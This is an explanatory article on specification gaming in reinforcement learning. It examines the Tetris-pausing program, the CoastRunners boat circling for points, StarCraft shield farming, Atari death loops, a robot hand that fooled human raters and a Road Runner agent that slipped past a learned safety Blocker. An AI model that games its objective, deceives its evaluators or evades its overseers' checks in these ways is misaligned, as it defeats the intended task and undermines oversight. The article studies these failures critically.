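# AI strategies that obey the rules but defeat the task: pausing Tetris forever and circling for points

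## Rewards, rules and the point of a task

Programs that learn or search for high scores sometimes score well within the rules without doing the task. Tom Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, described a program that plays Nintendo games by trying button presses and keeping those that increase certain numbers in the console's memory. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, then paused the game just before the piece that would have ended it, and left it paused. The AI company OpenAI trained a program to maximize its score in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without completing the course.

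Both programs played within the rules of their games. Pause is a button on the controller, and the targets in CoastRunners are there for players to hit. People disagree about whether such behaviour is a kind of cheating, a designer's mistake or the right answer to the problem as posed. Their arguments use some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

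### A maze with one exit

In a simple example, a program starts at the entrance of a maze drawn on a grid and moves one square north, south, east or west at each step. The program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on, including the walls and exit, is its *environment*. After each step the agent receives a *reward*: 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for any other move. One run from start to end is an *episode*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. For a small maze, the policy could be a list with one direction for every square. For anything bigger, it is usually a neural network, which training adjusts so that the agent collects more reward.

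More reward over the whole episode, that is, and not just on the next step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. How much less depends on the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 written γ:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward that lies k steps ahead is therefore multiplied by γᵏ. Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99 (he is not the Murphy who wrote the Tetris program). A final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, if it takes 15 steps to reach, and 0.84 if it takes 17, so a 15-step route through the maze is worth more than a 17-step one. With γ = 1, both routes are worth exactly 1, and so is any longer route that reaches the exit. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so an agent that isn't right beside the exit has no reason to prefer one move over another.

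Kevin Murphy also interprets the discount factor γ by treating the interaction as if it had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. With γ = 0.99, the interaction would last about a hundred steps on average.

An *optimal policy* is one whose expected return is at least as high as that of any other policy, given the reward and the environment. "Expected" means averaged over chance, which would matter if the floor were slippery and the agent sometimes slid a square too far. In the maze as described, taking the 15-step route is optimal. Calling a policy optimal doesn't mean that people would approve of it. Changing the reward or moving a wall can make a different policy optimal.

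### Why the reward is seldom the goal itself

The maze reward matches the designer's goal, because the agent earns it by reaching the exit. In a large maze, though, it is close to useless. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and if it never reaches the exit, every episode returns 0 and the agent has nothing to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe this situation as common. A reward that matches the true task exactly is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and in practice experts replace it with a denser one they find by trial and error.

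NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is an extreme case. To win, a player must reach the bottom of a randomly generated dungeon, fetch an amulet and carry it back to the surface. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that a computer can easily detect a win. But wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train NetHack agents on the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending through the dungeon. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended task.

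Other goals need a proxy because nobody can write them down precisely. Dharna and colleagues give the example of keeping a suitably polite tone in conversation. After the boat episode, OpenAI also wrote that it is often infeasible to capture exactly what one wants, so people use imperfect measures that are easy to take, and that this often works well. The company had assumed that the CoastRunners score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. This was a reasonable assumption, since a player who races round the course hits targets along the way.

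A designer can also keep the true goal and add *shaping rewards*, extra rewards for intermediate steps that make the task easier to learn. In the maze this might be a coin worth 0.1, placed on the way to the exit. If the agent can take the coin only once, it helps guide the agent to the exit. But if the coin reappears and the agent can reach it every four steps, circling for ever returns 0.1 × (0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + 0.99¹² + …), or about 2.44. Walking out returns less than 1, even with one coin collected on the way. The coin was meant to help the agent learn to leave the maze, but the optimal policy is now to stay in it for ever.

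Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note more generally in *Specification gaming* that shaping rewards can change the optimal policy unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, that means the extra rewards cancel out over any loop that returns to its starting point, which the rewards from the reappearing coin do not.

### Three conditions

An *in-rules degenerate strategy* is behaviour that the rules allow, that uses no bug, and that leaves the intended task undone. The *intended task* is what the designer wanted done, whether or not the reward reflects it. "Degenerate" has its mathematical sense here. Three points on a straight line form a degenerate triangle, which meets the definition of a triangle but lacks what makes triangles interesting.

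Two of these conditions depend on people's intentions, and the people may be different in each case. A bug is a departure from what the software's makers meant it to do, while the intended task is whatever the people who set up the training had in mind. The makers of CoastRunners presumably meant the targets to reappear, and OpenAI meant the boat to race. The software worked for both groups, and the problem arose because OpenAI used the game's score for a purpose its makers had not designed it for.

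The two forms that matter most are stalling and point farming. *Stalling*, as in the paused Tetris game, keeps an episode from ending in order to avoid a bad result. Suppose the maze had a pit that deducts 1 point instead of an exit, every path led to the pit, and the agent could stand still. Falling in after 15 steps would return −0.86, and falling in after 100 steps would return −0.37, because discounting shrinks distant losses. Standing still forever would return 0, which is better than either. *Point farming*, as with the coin and the lagoon, repeats a cycle of actions that gives reward each time. A farming agent may also never finish its episode, but it keeps going to collect reward, whereas a stalling agent can earn nothing and still do better than if it lost.

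Some strategies obey the rules but defeat the task without stalling or farming points. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top but left nothing on the blue block. No rule forbade this, and the software did not malfunction.

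These strategies are all forms of *specification gaming*, or *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the stated objective without achieving the intended one. The term also covers exploits of faulty software. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulator. The remaining cases, in which the AI stays within the rules, are harder to judge because there is no broken code to point to.

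### Surfing on boxes, and move 37

It is not always obvious where bugs begin. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders got +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers got the opposite. Neither team got any reward for touching the boxes.

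Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that after almost 390 million games, the seekers began to "surf". A seeker would bring a box up to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climb the ramp, jump onto the box and ride it across the arena, looking over the walls of the hiders' forts. In a passage that Dharna and colleagues quote, the researchers explained that agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were standing on the ground, so a seeker could propel a box while standing on it. By about 458 million games, the hiders had learned to lock the boxes before the seekers reached them.

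Dharna and colleagues call box surfing the exploitation of a bug in the physics simulator. That seems fair, because surfing depends on a kind of motion that solid boxes and floors wouldn't allow. The label is debatable, though, since Quanta Magazine noted that nothing in the program prohibited climbing on boxes, and Baker described the discovery as exciting, a word people don't usually use for a software fault. The experiment also produced a clearer bug. Hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at just the right angle would pass through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

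The surfing seekers also differ from the Tetris program in that they did their job of finding the hiders, though by dubious means. The Tetris program stopped playing Tetris, even though every component worked as its makers intended. People tend to miss this difference when they list these stories together.

In an earlier episode from the same project, before the arena had walls, hiders learned to pick up a movable wall and run backwards behind it forever, out of the seekers' sight. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases into flawed rewards and under-constrained environments, and they admit that this one could have fit either category. The project's researchers changed both the environment and the reward, adding walls around the arena and a penalty for straying too far outside it.

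In March 2016, by contrast, an AI astonished people with a strategy that nobody wanted to fix. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, was playing the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, in a position that players call a shoulder hit. David Silver, who led the work, later recalled that players learn from a young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line, and that some onlookers thought the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. AlphaGo won the game. Professionals have since adopted the idea, and Dharna and colleagues cite research that found human play improved after programs like AlphaGo appeared.

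AlphaGo's move 37 defied convention without breaking the rules, and so does pausing Tetris forever. The difference is in how the reward relates to the task. AlphaGo was trained to win, which is what its designers wanted, so an unusual winning move still accomplished the task. Krakovna and colleagues put move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of a spectrum, ordered by how correctly the designer had specified the task, and they concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The mechanics of learning don't distinguish them either, since the same process of maximizing return produces both.

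### What would settle the matter

People hold three views of AI strategies that obey the rules but defeat the task. The first is that they are gaming, and the behaviour itself is at fault because the agent meets the letter of its objective at the expense of the purpose. The second blames poor reward design, since the agent did what its training rewarded and a person chose what to reward. The third is that they are legitimate optima, correct solutions to the problem as posed, with no fault in them. The same people can hold more than one of these views. For Krakovna and colleagues, an agent that finds a loophole is a good sign if one is testing learning algorithms and a problem if one wants the blocks stacked.

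A case report establishes that a behaviour happened with one program and one reward, but not how common it is, because researchers write up the runs that surprised them and forget the dull ones. Even the careful collection by Dharna and colleagues is a sample of memorable events. It contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly told by the scientists involved.

Mathematics can show whether circling or stalling is the optimal policy under a given reward, as with the coin and the pit above. This matters especially for the third verdict, because bad learning can also trap a program in a loop that isn't optimal. But the mathematics doesn't settle whether a real agent, with limited training, will find the optimal policy. Experiments can help answer that. A researcher changes only the reward, the discount factor or the layout of the targets, and sees whether the circling stops.

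Unlike the game-playing agents, language models, the programs behind chatbots, receive their tasks in words. The instruction contains part of the user's intention, so when a model exploits a loophole, one can check whether the user had told it what the task was for. Human practice provides another kind of evidence. The way referees and rule-makers treat a player who runs down the clock shows whether people punish the player, rewrite the rule or applaud when they see the same conduct in one another, though it doesn't show how a program learns.

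## The program that paused Tetris

Tom Murphy wrote his program to play any game for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a home console, and developed it almost entirely on Super Mario Bros. He then tried it with the same settings on six other games, including Tetris. His paper covers the pause that made the program well known in two sentences and a picture caption, which describe what happened but don't really explain it. The program probably paused because of how it measured progress.

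### Numbers that go up

The console has 2,048 bytes of working memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and games usually keep important values at fixed places in that memory. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the current world, and the next byte the level. Murphy ran the games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, so his software could read every byte after every frame, 60 times a second. It did not use the picture or the sound.

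Murphy split the job between two programs, learnfun and playfun. In *Learnfun and Playfun*, the abstract of a conference talk, he says that learnfun deduces what "winning" is from a person's play, and playfun searches for the button presses that "win" the most. To make the deduction possible, he assumed that winning always means that some value goes up, such as the score or the player's position in the level.

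A single byte is often not enough to track progress. In Super Mario Bros., World 2-1 comes after World 1-4, so the level byte drops from 4 to 1, and anyone watching only that byte would mistake a big advance for a setback. Comparing the pair (world, level) in *lexicographic order*, the order of words in a dictionary, solves this. The first entry decides, and the second matters only when the first entries are equal. So (1, 2) ranks above (1, 1), and (2, 1) ranks above (1, 4). The same rule works for longer lists, such as world, level, screen and position on the screen.

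The program learnfun builds its lists of memory locations from a short recording of a person playing, without being told which bytes hold the world and the level. For Super Mario Bros., the recording was 4,000 frames, or a little over a minute. Learnfun starts with an empty list and adds randomly chosen locations one at a time, provided that the list as a whole never goes down during the recording and that each new location breaks at least one tie. It stops when no location qualifies. Even good play involves some steps back, as when Mario turns round to get past an obstacle, so learnfun repeats the procedure on short stretches of the recording and on widely spaced frames. This produces many orderings that generally go up when a person plays.

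Each ordering then gets a weight equal to its rank at the end of the recording minus its rank at the start, on a scale from 0 to 1. Murphy's ideal ordering climbs steadily from its lowest point on the first frame to its highest on the last.

Games' internal counters fit that description. They increase as the frames go by, whatever the player does, and learnfun cannot tell them apart from achievements. Murphy thought he could see such counters among the orderings for both Super Mario Bros. and Tetris.

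### Forty futures

Murphy first used these orderings to pick the best of all 256 combinations of the eight buttons at each frame. Mario did no more than twitch in place, because one frame of input rarely changes anything by the next frame. Murphy therefore cut the human recording into ten-frame pieces, each a sixth of a second long, which he called motifs. Playfun builds its play from these motifs, using the common ones more often.

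Looking a sixth of a second ahead is still too short. Once Mario is halfway through a jump that won't clear the pit, he is going to die whatever the player presses. So playfun keeps a stock of 40 "futures", each of them a string of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long, or roughly one to thirteen seconds. For every sixth of a second of play, it goes through the same routine:

1. It takes the first ten frames of each future as a candidate for the next move.
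2. It plays each candidate in the emulator and then tries all 40 futures from that point, going back to a saved copy of the game each time. With 40 candidates, this makes 1,600 trial runs.
3. It commits to the candidate after which the futures produced the largest gains.
4. It drops the five worst futures, replaces another seven poor ones with altered copies of the best, and extends the rest with more motifs.

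When playfun picks a move, it adds up only the futures in which the orderings rise. Murphy reasons that the program doesn't have to follow a bad future if a better one is available. Losses count only when playfun decides which futures to discard.

All this is slow. On a high-end desktop computer, an hour of searching produced about 16 seconds of play.

Nothing in the routine refers to losing, so death matters only through its effect on the bytes that the orderings track, and that effect can be small. After clearing World 1-2 for the first time, Mario jumped into the first pit of 1-3. Murphy believed that this was the best future available, since dying set Mario back by only one screen and the number of lives was not part of the objective. With 13 dots left, all too far away to show up in any future, Pac-Man ran into the ghosts. The orderings also count only increases, so in The Karate Kid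 the program could not register that the opponent's health was falling, even though lowering it is the main aim of the game.

### How Start got in, and why waiting looked good

A program that builds its play from pieces of a human recording is mostly limited to the buttons the human pressed. The recordings included Start because players need it to get through the menus. Bubble Bobble takes two presses of Start to begin, and Tetris has several screens of menus, which took up the first fifth of Murphy's Tetris recording. During play, Start pauses the game.

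The menus probably explain the pause, but only in the sense that Start would hardly have been available if the recording had begun after them. Playfun could still have introduced Start, because it sometimes swaps pairs of buttons, including Start and Select, when it makes altered copies of a future.

The clocks explain why playfun would choose to pause. While developing the program, Murphy noticed that waiting usually improves some of the orderings, because the frame counters and the music cursor (the byte or bytes that mark the current place in the soundtrack) keep running. This caused trouble even without Start. Playfun raises the weight of a motif when a move that matches it seems to bring progress, and sometimes the motif "press no buttons" gained so much weight that all 40 futures consisted of waiting. Murphy stopped this by capping the weights and keeping a few futures completely random.

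From time to time, Playfun also tries to improve its last few hundred frames, for instance by cutting stretches out. Murphy points out in a footnote that if an ordering includes a frame counter or the music cursor, a shorter sequence always scores below a longer one that is otherwise equivalent. In that case, Playfun would not cut out a useless delay.

Pausing differs from waiting in most games because it also stops the danger. If a player presses nothing in Tetris, pieces still fall on the stack, and Mario eventually runs out of time.

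### A thousand frames of Bubble Bobble

The clearest evidence on pausing comes from Bubble Bobble. Early in that run, the program wasted the lives of its dinosaur, Bub. Murphy thought this was because dying looked like a fast way to reach the corner where Bub comes back to life. On Bub's last life, the program played more carefully. With monsters closing in, it paused the game for about a thousand frames, nearly 17 seconds, then unpaused it and quickly killed three monsters. Bub eventually reached level 5, although Murphy's recording stopped at the beginning of level 4.

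Murphy tentatively gives two reasons for the pause. The first is that a paused game "probably" looks like modest progress, since the music cursor and similar bytes keep advancing. The second is that pausing lets the program discard bad futures until it happens on a good one. Each round of the search uses up ten frames of every future, discards the worst and adds new material at random, so the futures keep changing while Bub stays where he is.

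The clocks keep playfun from rejecting the pause, and the turnover of futures makes the pause useful. Nobody designed this tactic, but it worked, and Bub survived and went on to clear the screen. A human player who paused to think for 17 seconds would be doing much the same. However, pauses became so frequent by level 5 that Murphy ended the run, partly because he wanted to see some other games before his deadline.

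### The Tetris run

The program kept entering the Tetris menu and backing out to the title screen, and took several seconds to start a game. Murphy thought it then placed the pieces worse than random play would have. He suspected the scoring was to blame, because the game awards a few points for each piece that lands, which rewards placing pieces quickly but not fitting them together. As the screen filled up, he saw a little play that looked like Tetris, probably because some of the futures now reached the end of the game, but the program never cleared a line.

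A reader in *A general technique for automating NES games* (2013), a MetaFilter discussion, suggested a reason for this. Completing a line takes many pieces, and its reward comes too late to show up in futures of a few seconds, whereas a ghost in Pac-Man is a danger well within that range. This is only a guess, but it is consistent with the limit of 800 frames, about 13 seconds, on any future.

The program then paused the game. Murphy called this the only clever thing it did in the run and added that "the only winning move is not to play", a line from *WarGames*, a film in which a military computer concludes this about nuclear war.

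The joke is more accurate than it sounds. According to *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of programs that play the game, every game of Tetris ends with probability 1, because some sequences of pieces defeat even a perfect player. A player with unlimited time who cared only about never losing would have to stop playing at some point. But this can't be why playfun paused, because it looked only seconds ahead, and its own stacking had brought it close to losing.

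Murphy doesn't say why the program paused, except to remark in the caption that death was imminent. The explanation below is an inference from the rest of his paper.

His explanation of Bubble Bobble also fits Tetris quite well. If some of the frame counters in the Tetris orderings kept running during a pause, a future spent paused would show a small gain. A future in which the game ended would probably show few gains or none, because the memory would reset for a new game. Playfun chooses its moves by adding up gains, so a small gain from a clock would be enough to make it choose the pause, without any fear of losing.

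Some outside evidence supports the idea that the clocks kept running. On TASVideos, a site for game runs planned frame by frame, one contributor demonstrates how to get a chosen piece in the original Nintendo Tetris by pausing for the right number of frames. Something in the game's memory must therefore keep changing during a pause, though not necessarily the bytes in Murphy's orderings.

The turnover of futures is also consistent with the Tetris pause. In Bubble Bobble, the pause lasted until a good future came up. In Tetris, with the stack at the top of the screen, there may have been no good future, so the program could keep searching without ever finding a reason to press Start again. If so, the same mechanism produced a useful tactic in Bubble Bobble and an endless stall in Tetris because only the Bubble Bobble position could still be saved.

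This reading also makes stalling harder to distinguish from point farming, because it implies the stalled program was gaining small amounts of apparent progress from a clock.

### What the retellings change

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a long list of cases from researchers and others, describes the program as pausing Tetris indefinitely "to avoid losing". The video game website Kotaku also wrote that the AI paused the game to prevent itself from ever losing. Other accounts add that it learned to do this.

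This is a fair description of what happened on the screen, but the program had no objective of avoiding losses, or even a penalty for them. In the same list's entry on Bubble Bobble, the program dies on purpose to move across the screen, which would be odd behaviour for something built to avoid losing. Playfun may still have scored the end of a game badly, as Bub's caution on his last life suggests, but if so, this was a side effect of resetting the memory.

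Playfun found the pause by search, a few seconds before it was needed, rather than learning it as a reinforcement learning agent would. It took its objective from a recording, experimented on a perfect copy of the game, and could go back to any saved moment. It had no reward signal and no policy that improved from one game to the next. The closest it came to learning during play was adjusting the motif weights.

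For the same reason, we can't conclude from this run that pausing was an optimal policy. It was the best move playfun found, by its own scoring, from 40 partly random futures.

A comment in *NES-game playing AI*, an early thread on the forum LessWrong, took the ending of Murphy's video as an example of people writing a utility function, a formula for how good each outcome is, without foreseeing where it would lead. This explanation is more accurate than the one about avoiding losses, but nobody wrote this particular function. Murphy wrote the method for constructing it, and learnfun applied that method to a short recording of a person playing. The recording showed how numbers rise during play but contained no example of what to avoid. Murphy considered adding a recording of a player dying, which he thought would help in many ways, but decided against it because it would complicate the design.

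With these corrections, pausing Tetris is still a degenerate strategy within the rules. It didn't rely on a bug, although Playfun did exploit bugs elsewhere. In Super Mario Bros., it discovered that Mario counts as stomping on an enemy whenever he is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him, and it used the extra bounce to reach a platform.

### One run at a joke conference

There is little reason to doubt that the pause happened, although Murphy presented the work at SIGBOVIK, a conference held on 1 April, in a paper full of jokes. Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* noted that the event prominently features spoof research, but found no source that called this work a prank. Murphy wrote that it was "100% real" and published the code and videos of the play, so others could watch the program and run it themselves.

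The cause is much less certain. Murphy ran most of the games once, using a short recording of his own play, and reports a single ending for Tetris. Learnfun and playfun make random choices, so a second run might have ended differently. He also doesn't say how long he left the game paused, so "forever" is a natural extrapolation.

He was also still learning how his own software worked. While writing the paper, he discovered that he had been calculating the weights of the orderings wrongly, and correcting the error improved the play enormously. The Tetris run came after this correction, but he had misunderstood part of the program until a few weeks or days before, so the program is a poor basis for confident claims about why it did something.

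One could easily test this explanation by removing the frame counters and the music cursor from the orderings and running Tetris several more times. If the program still paused, the clocks would not be the reason. One could also begin the recording after the menus. Murphy reports no such test. Dharna and colleagues observe that such stories circulate mainly as cautionary tales and amusing anecdotes, seldom with formal documentation. The Tetris pause is better documented than most, with a paper, code and video, but people still turned it into a story about a program that was afraid to lose.

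### The trouble with banning Start

The simplest fix would have been to forbid the Start button once play had begun. Murphy found that Start turned up in play "in annoying ways" whenever it was among the motifs, but he did not feel good about simply blacklisting it.

He doesn't give his reasons, but they are easy to guess from his aims. He wanted a method that needed no detailed knowledge of any game, and a special rule for one button would build in a little of that knowledge. The Start button is also needed in menus, and pausing had been useful in Bubble Bobble.

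Murphy suggested letting playfun skip a turn instead, so that it could leave the game exactly where it was while it searched for better futures. In Bubble Bobble, this might well keep the benefit of the long pause and remove the pause from the recording. It is harder to see how it would help in Tetris. If no future could save the game, playfun might keep skipping turns, which would leave the emulator stopped rather than the game paused.

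## The boat that circled for points, and similar reports

Murphy's program probably paused Tetris because of its custom measure of progress. The boat in CoastRunners is a simpler case, because OpenAI trained it on the game's own score.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the company's account in December 2016, had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games. Players score by hitting targets along the route and earn no points for getting round the course, although most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats.

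In the lagoon, the agent timed its circles to hit the three targets just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. Even so, it scored 20 percent higher than human players on average, and Clark and Amodei say its score was higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

### What the 20 percent measures

Clark and Amodei don't report who the human players were, how many there were or what they were trying to do, but they remark that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. If these players did, a boat trained only to score points was compared with people who were mostly racing. A person told to ignore the race and collect points might also have found the lagoon and outscored the boat.

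Clark and Amodei also don't report whether circling was the optimal policy. Even if no boat can score as much by racing normally, another strategy could still beat this particular circle. A different loop might have scored more, or a boat might do best by circling for most of the race and crossing the line at the end, depending on whether finishing earns anything and whether the race has a time limit. Their account doesn't include scores, a discount factor, the episode length or the number of training runs, so readers can't work out the optimal policy from it. Other researchers later rebuilt the race on a small grid, where the best policy is easy to calculate.

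Clark and Amodei proposed several remedies but didn't report trying any of them on the boat. One was to have the agent imitate people, which avoids the need to write a reward. Since most people would try to finish the race, the agent would too. They don't mention that an agent that only copies people is unlikely to come up with anything like AlphaGo's move 37.

They also suggested that people could rate the agent's runs or share control with it, and thought a very small amount of feedback might have prevented the circling. That seems plausible, because anyone watching the boat can see that it isn't racing. Other failures are harder to see. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people judged from a screen whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so the hand only appeared to grasp it. The researchers had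 to add visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

Their last suggestion was to train an agent on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward from them. In a racing game, that reward might prioritize finishing the race. They warned that this could go wrong too. An agent trained on games in which driving off the road carries only a small penalty might treat it as unimportant where the stakes were higher.

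### The boat in later accounts

Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind in 2020, give a different account. They say the agent "was given a shaping reward for hitting green blocks", which changed the optimal policy to going in circles.

According to OpenAI, nobody added a reward for the targets. The game gave points for hitting them, and the agent learned from that score. A designer can remove a shaping reward that distorts the task and still have the main reward, but if OpenAI had removed the points for targets, the agent might have had nothing left to learn from.

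DeepMind's reading has some merit, since the makers of CoastRunners presumably put targets along the route to draw players along it, which is the purpose of a shaping reward. But they were designing a game for people, who mostly want to win the race anyway. Krakovna and colleagues also state that circling was the optimal policy, but OpenAI never showed that it was.

Dharna and colleagues mistakenly call CoastRunners an Atari game and list it as part of the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard set of Atari games for testing agents. OpenAI ran it through Universe, its own software for training agents, and illustrated its account with a screenshot of a web game. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, but it is awkward in a collection that sets out to verify the history of its anecdotes. They think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or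 the course had lacked a lagoon, so one can't judge a reward without looking at the environment.

The boat is listed as *Incident 65* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures. The entry lists OpenAI as both the developer of the system and the party it harmed. The boat was a training experiment with a goal OpenAI had chosen, but an automatic classifier filed the case under AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, and placed it after deployment. The database's only source for the incident is OpenAI's post. These accounts all describe the same boat, so they are not separate evidence.

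### Enemies worth keeping alive

The StarCraft case has better evidence, because two groups saw the same behaviour and one of them published the learning curves. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, but by default the agents get reward for damaging and killing enemies, with a bonus for winning. Researchers can instead choose a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

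Some of the enemies are Protoss, a race whose units have shields that absorb damage and slowly grow back. The agents also earned reward for damaging shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to repeatedly shoot down enemies' shields and let them recover, even when they could have killed the enemies.

The learning curves come from *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which presents a training method called MA-Trace. Agents trained with it mastered every task tested except one, in which three Stalkers fight five Zealots. Stalkers can shoot from a distance but lose to Zealots up close, so a good team shoots while the Zealots are far away and retreats when they come near. After a little training, the agents won almost every battle. Later, their average return rose quickly, while their win rate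 fell and became unstable.

The order of events is informative because the agents had already learned to win, so they weren't farming shields for lack of a better strategy. Further training took them away from winning because farming earned more reward. The evidence is still limited. The curves are an example from training on one task, and the researchers say only that the agents "apparently" learned to keep the enemy alive.

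According to Dharna and colleagues, the benchmark's developers patched the shield exploit, but they don't explain how. Agents trained with MA-Trace still learned the behaviour in 2021. A reward for winning alone gives no credit for damage, but it can be exploited too. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the benchmark, recalled that in early experiments without the shaping reward, the agents ran out of the area in which they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle competently for them. The developers changed the software so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. This second exploit depended on a fault in how the training software connected to the game, so it isn't an in-rules strategy, but it shows that agents may not do the task even when the reward matches the goal.

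### Watching the water

In the StarCraft battles, agents could earn the reward repeatedly because shields regenerated. An agent playing Pokémon Red could keep earning reward from changes in the scenery. A player of that game may take tens of thousands of actions to achieve anything substantial, such as winning a badge, so the programmer Peter Whidden encouraged his agent to explore by rewarding it for seeing new things. His software compared each new screen with a store of shrunken screenshots. If it found no close match, it rewarded the agent and added the screen to the store.

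At first this worked well, and the agent quickly left the room where the game begins. Then it stayed in one part of the starting town, where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked about. A screen already in the store couldn't earn a second reward, but the moving elements combined in so many ways that the picture kept changing enough to count as new. Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that these rewards were much easier to collect than the ones for going on to the next town. Raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward, fixed the problem, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

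Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after the idea that an agent rewarded for novelty would get stuck in front of a television showing random pictures. Dharna and colleagues point out that the problem arose only because the agent was rewarded for novelty, saw raw pixels and encountered random animations. If it had received only a list of the objects on the screen, a flower's swaying would not have counted as new. They add that the agent might then find an endless source of novelty in the lists.

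The hiders that ran away behind a movable wall are a less clear-cut failure. They spoiled the game, but they did stay out of sight, as their reward required. With a head start and no edges to the playing area, they always won. The researchers then added walls and a penalty for straying, so we can't tell from this case whether either change would have been enough alone. Dharna and colleagues assume the penalty was a backup in case agents got past the walls.

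### Dying for points

Two Atari agents found ways to benefit from losing a life. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents with an evolution strategy. The method makes hundreds of slightly altered copies of a neural network, has each copy play a game, and averages the alterations that scored best to produce the next network. It uses only the total score, without discounting later points.

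In Q*bert, a player hops between platforms to complete a level while avoiding enemies. One of the agents collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to gain an extra one, so it kept repeating the move.

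This loop relied on the game's ordinary rules that enemies chase the player and that points earn extra lives. It also relied on the researchers' choice to let each episode run through all the agent's lives, which they made to allow strategies that span several lives. If the episode had ended with the first death, the agent could not have scored any more points after the jump.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also reported a Q*bert result that is separate from the loop. Another agent completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game didn't advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score rose to almost a million. The researchers called this a bug and didn't know what caused it. The result was unreliable, since the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games.

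The bug makes the published scores a misleading guide to how well the loop scored. The three main training runs on Q*bert ended with average scores of about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100. The highest average almost certainly comes from the bug, because eight games of just under a million points, averaged over 30 games, give about that figure. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't say which run produced the loop. If it was one of the other two, the loop was far from the best policy available, at least if we count the bug. They also noticed that their method often got stuck for long periods in local optima, solutions that were better than anything similar but not the best overall.

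They describe similar farming in Alien, where the agent would pick up an item that made it invincible, then go to where enemies appear and kill them as they arrived. It couldn't tell when the invincibility ran out. The researchers thought the size of the rewards contributed to this behaviour. Many Atari experiments reduced every reward to +1 or −1, but theirs kept the original values, so behaviour that earned large rewards got more weight, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective.

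Road Runner is a clearer case of a loop that isn't optimal. The player runs from the Coyote and gets points for eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit, credited to earlier work, in which agents learn to die at a precise moment on Level 1 and so repeat part of the level. They earn more this way than they would on Level 2, because Level 2 takes a long time to master. An agent that could play Level 2 well would do better to move on, and Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck.

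The same kind of loop can have different causes. In StarCraft, the agents could already win, but the reward drew them away from winning. In Road Runner, dying seems worthwhile only until the agent learns to play Level 2. More practice, or more exploring of Level 2 while it still played badly, might have helped the Road Runner agent more than a better reward.

### Trying to stop the Road Runner agent

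The exploit was a secondary interest for Saunders and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a person could prevent an agent from ever making a serious mistake during training. In the experiment, they counted any death on Level 1 as a catastrophe. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours and blocked actions that were about to kill it. The researchers then trained a second neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over.

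The first version seemed to work at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without any supervision. The Blocker was still stopping the usual version of the exploit, but the agent had found another, moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. This looked so different from the deaths in the training data that the Blocker presumably didn't recognize it.

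The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training data and trained the Blocker again. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, though the agent still sometimes died. Without supervision, the rate was 0.005, fifty times as high.

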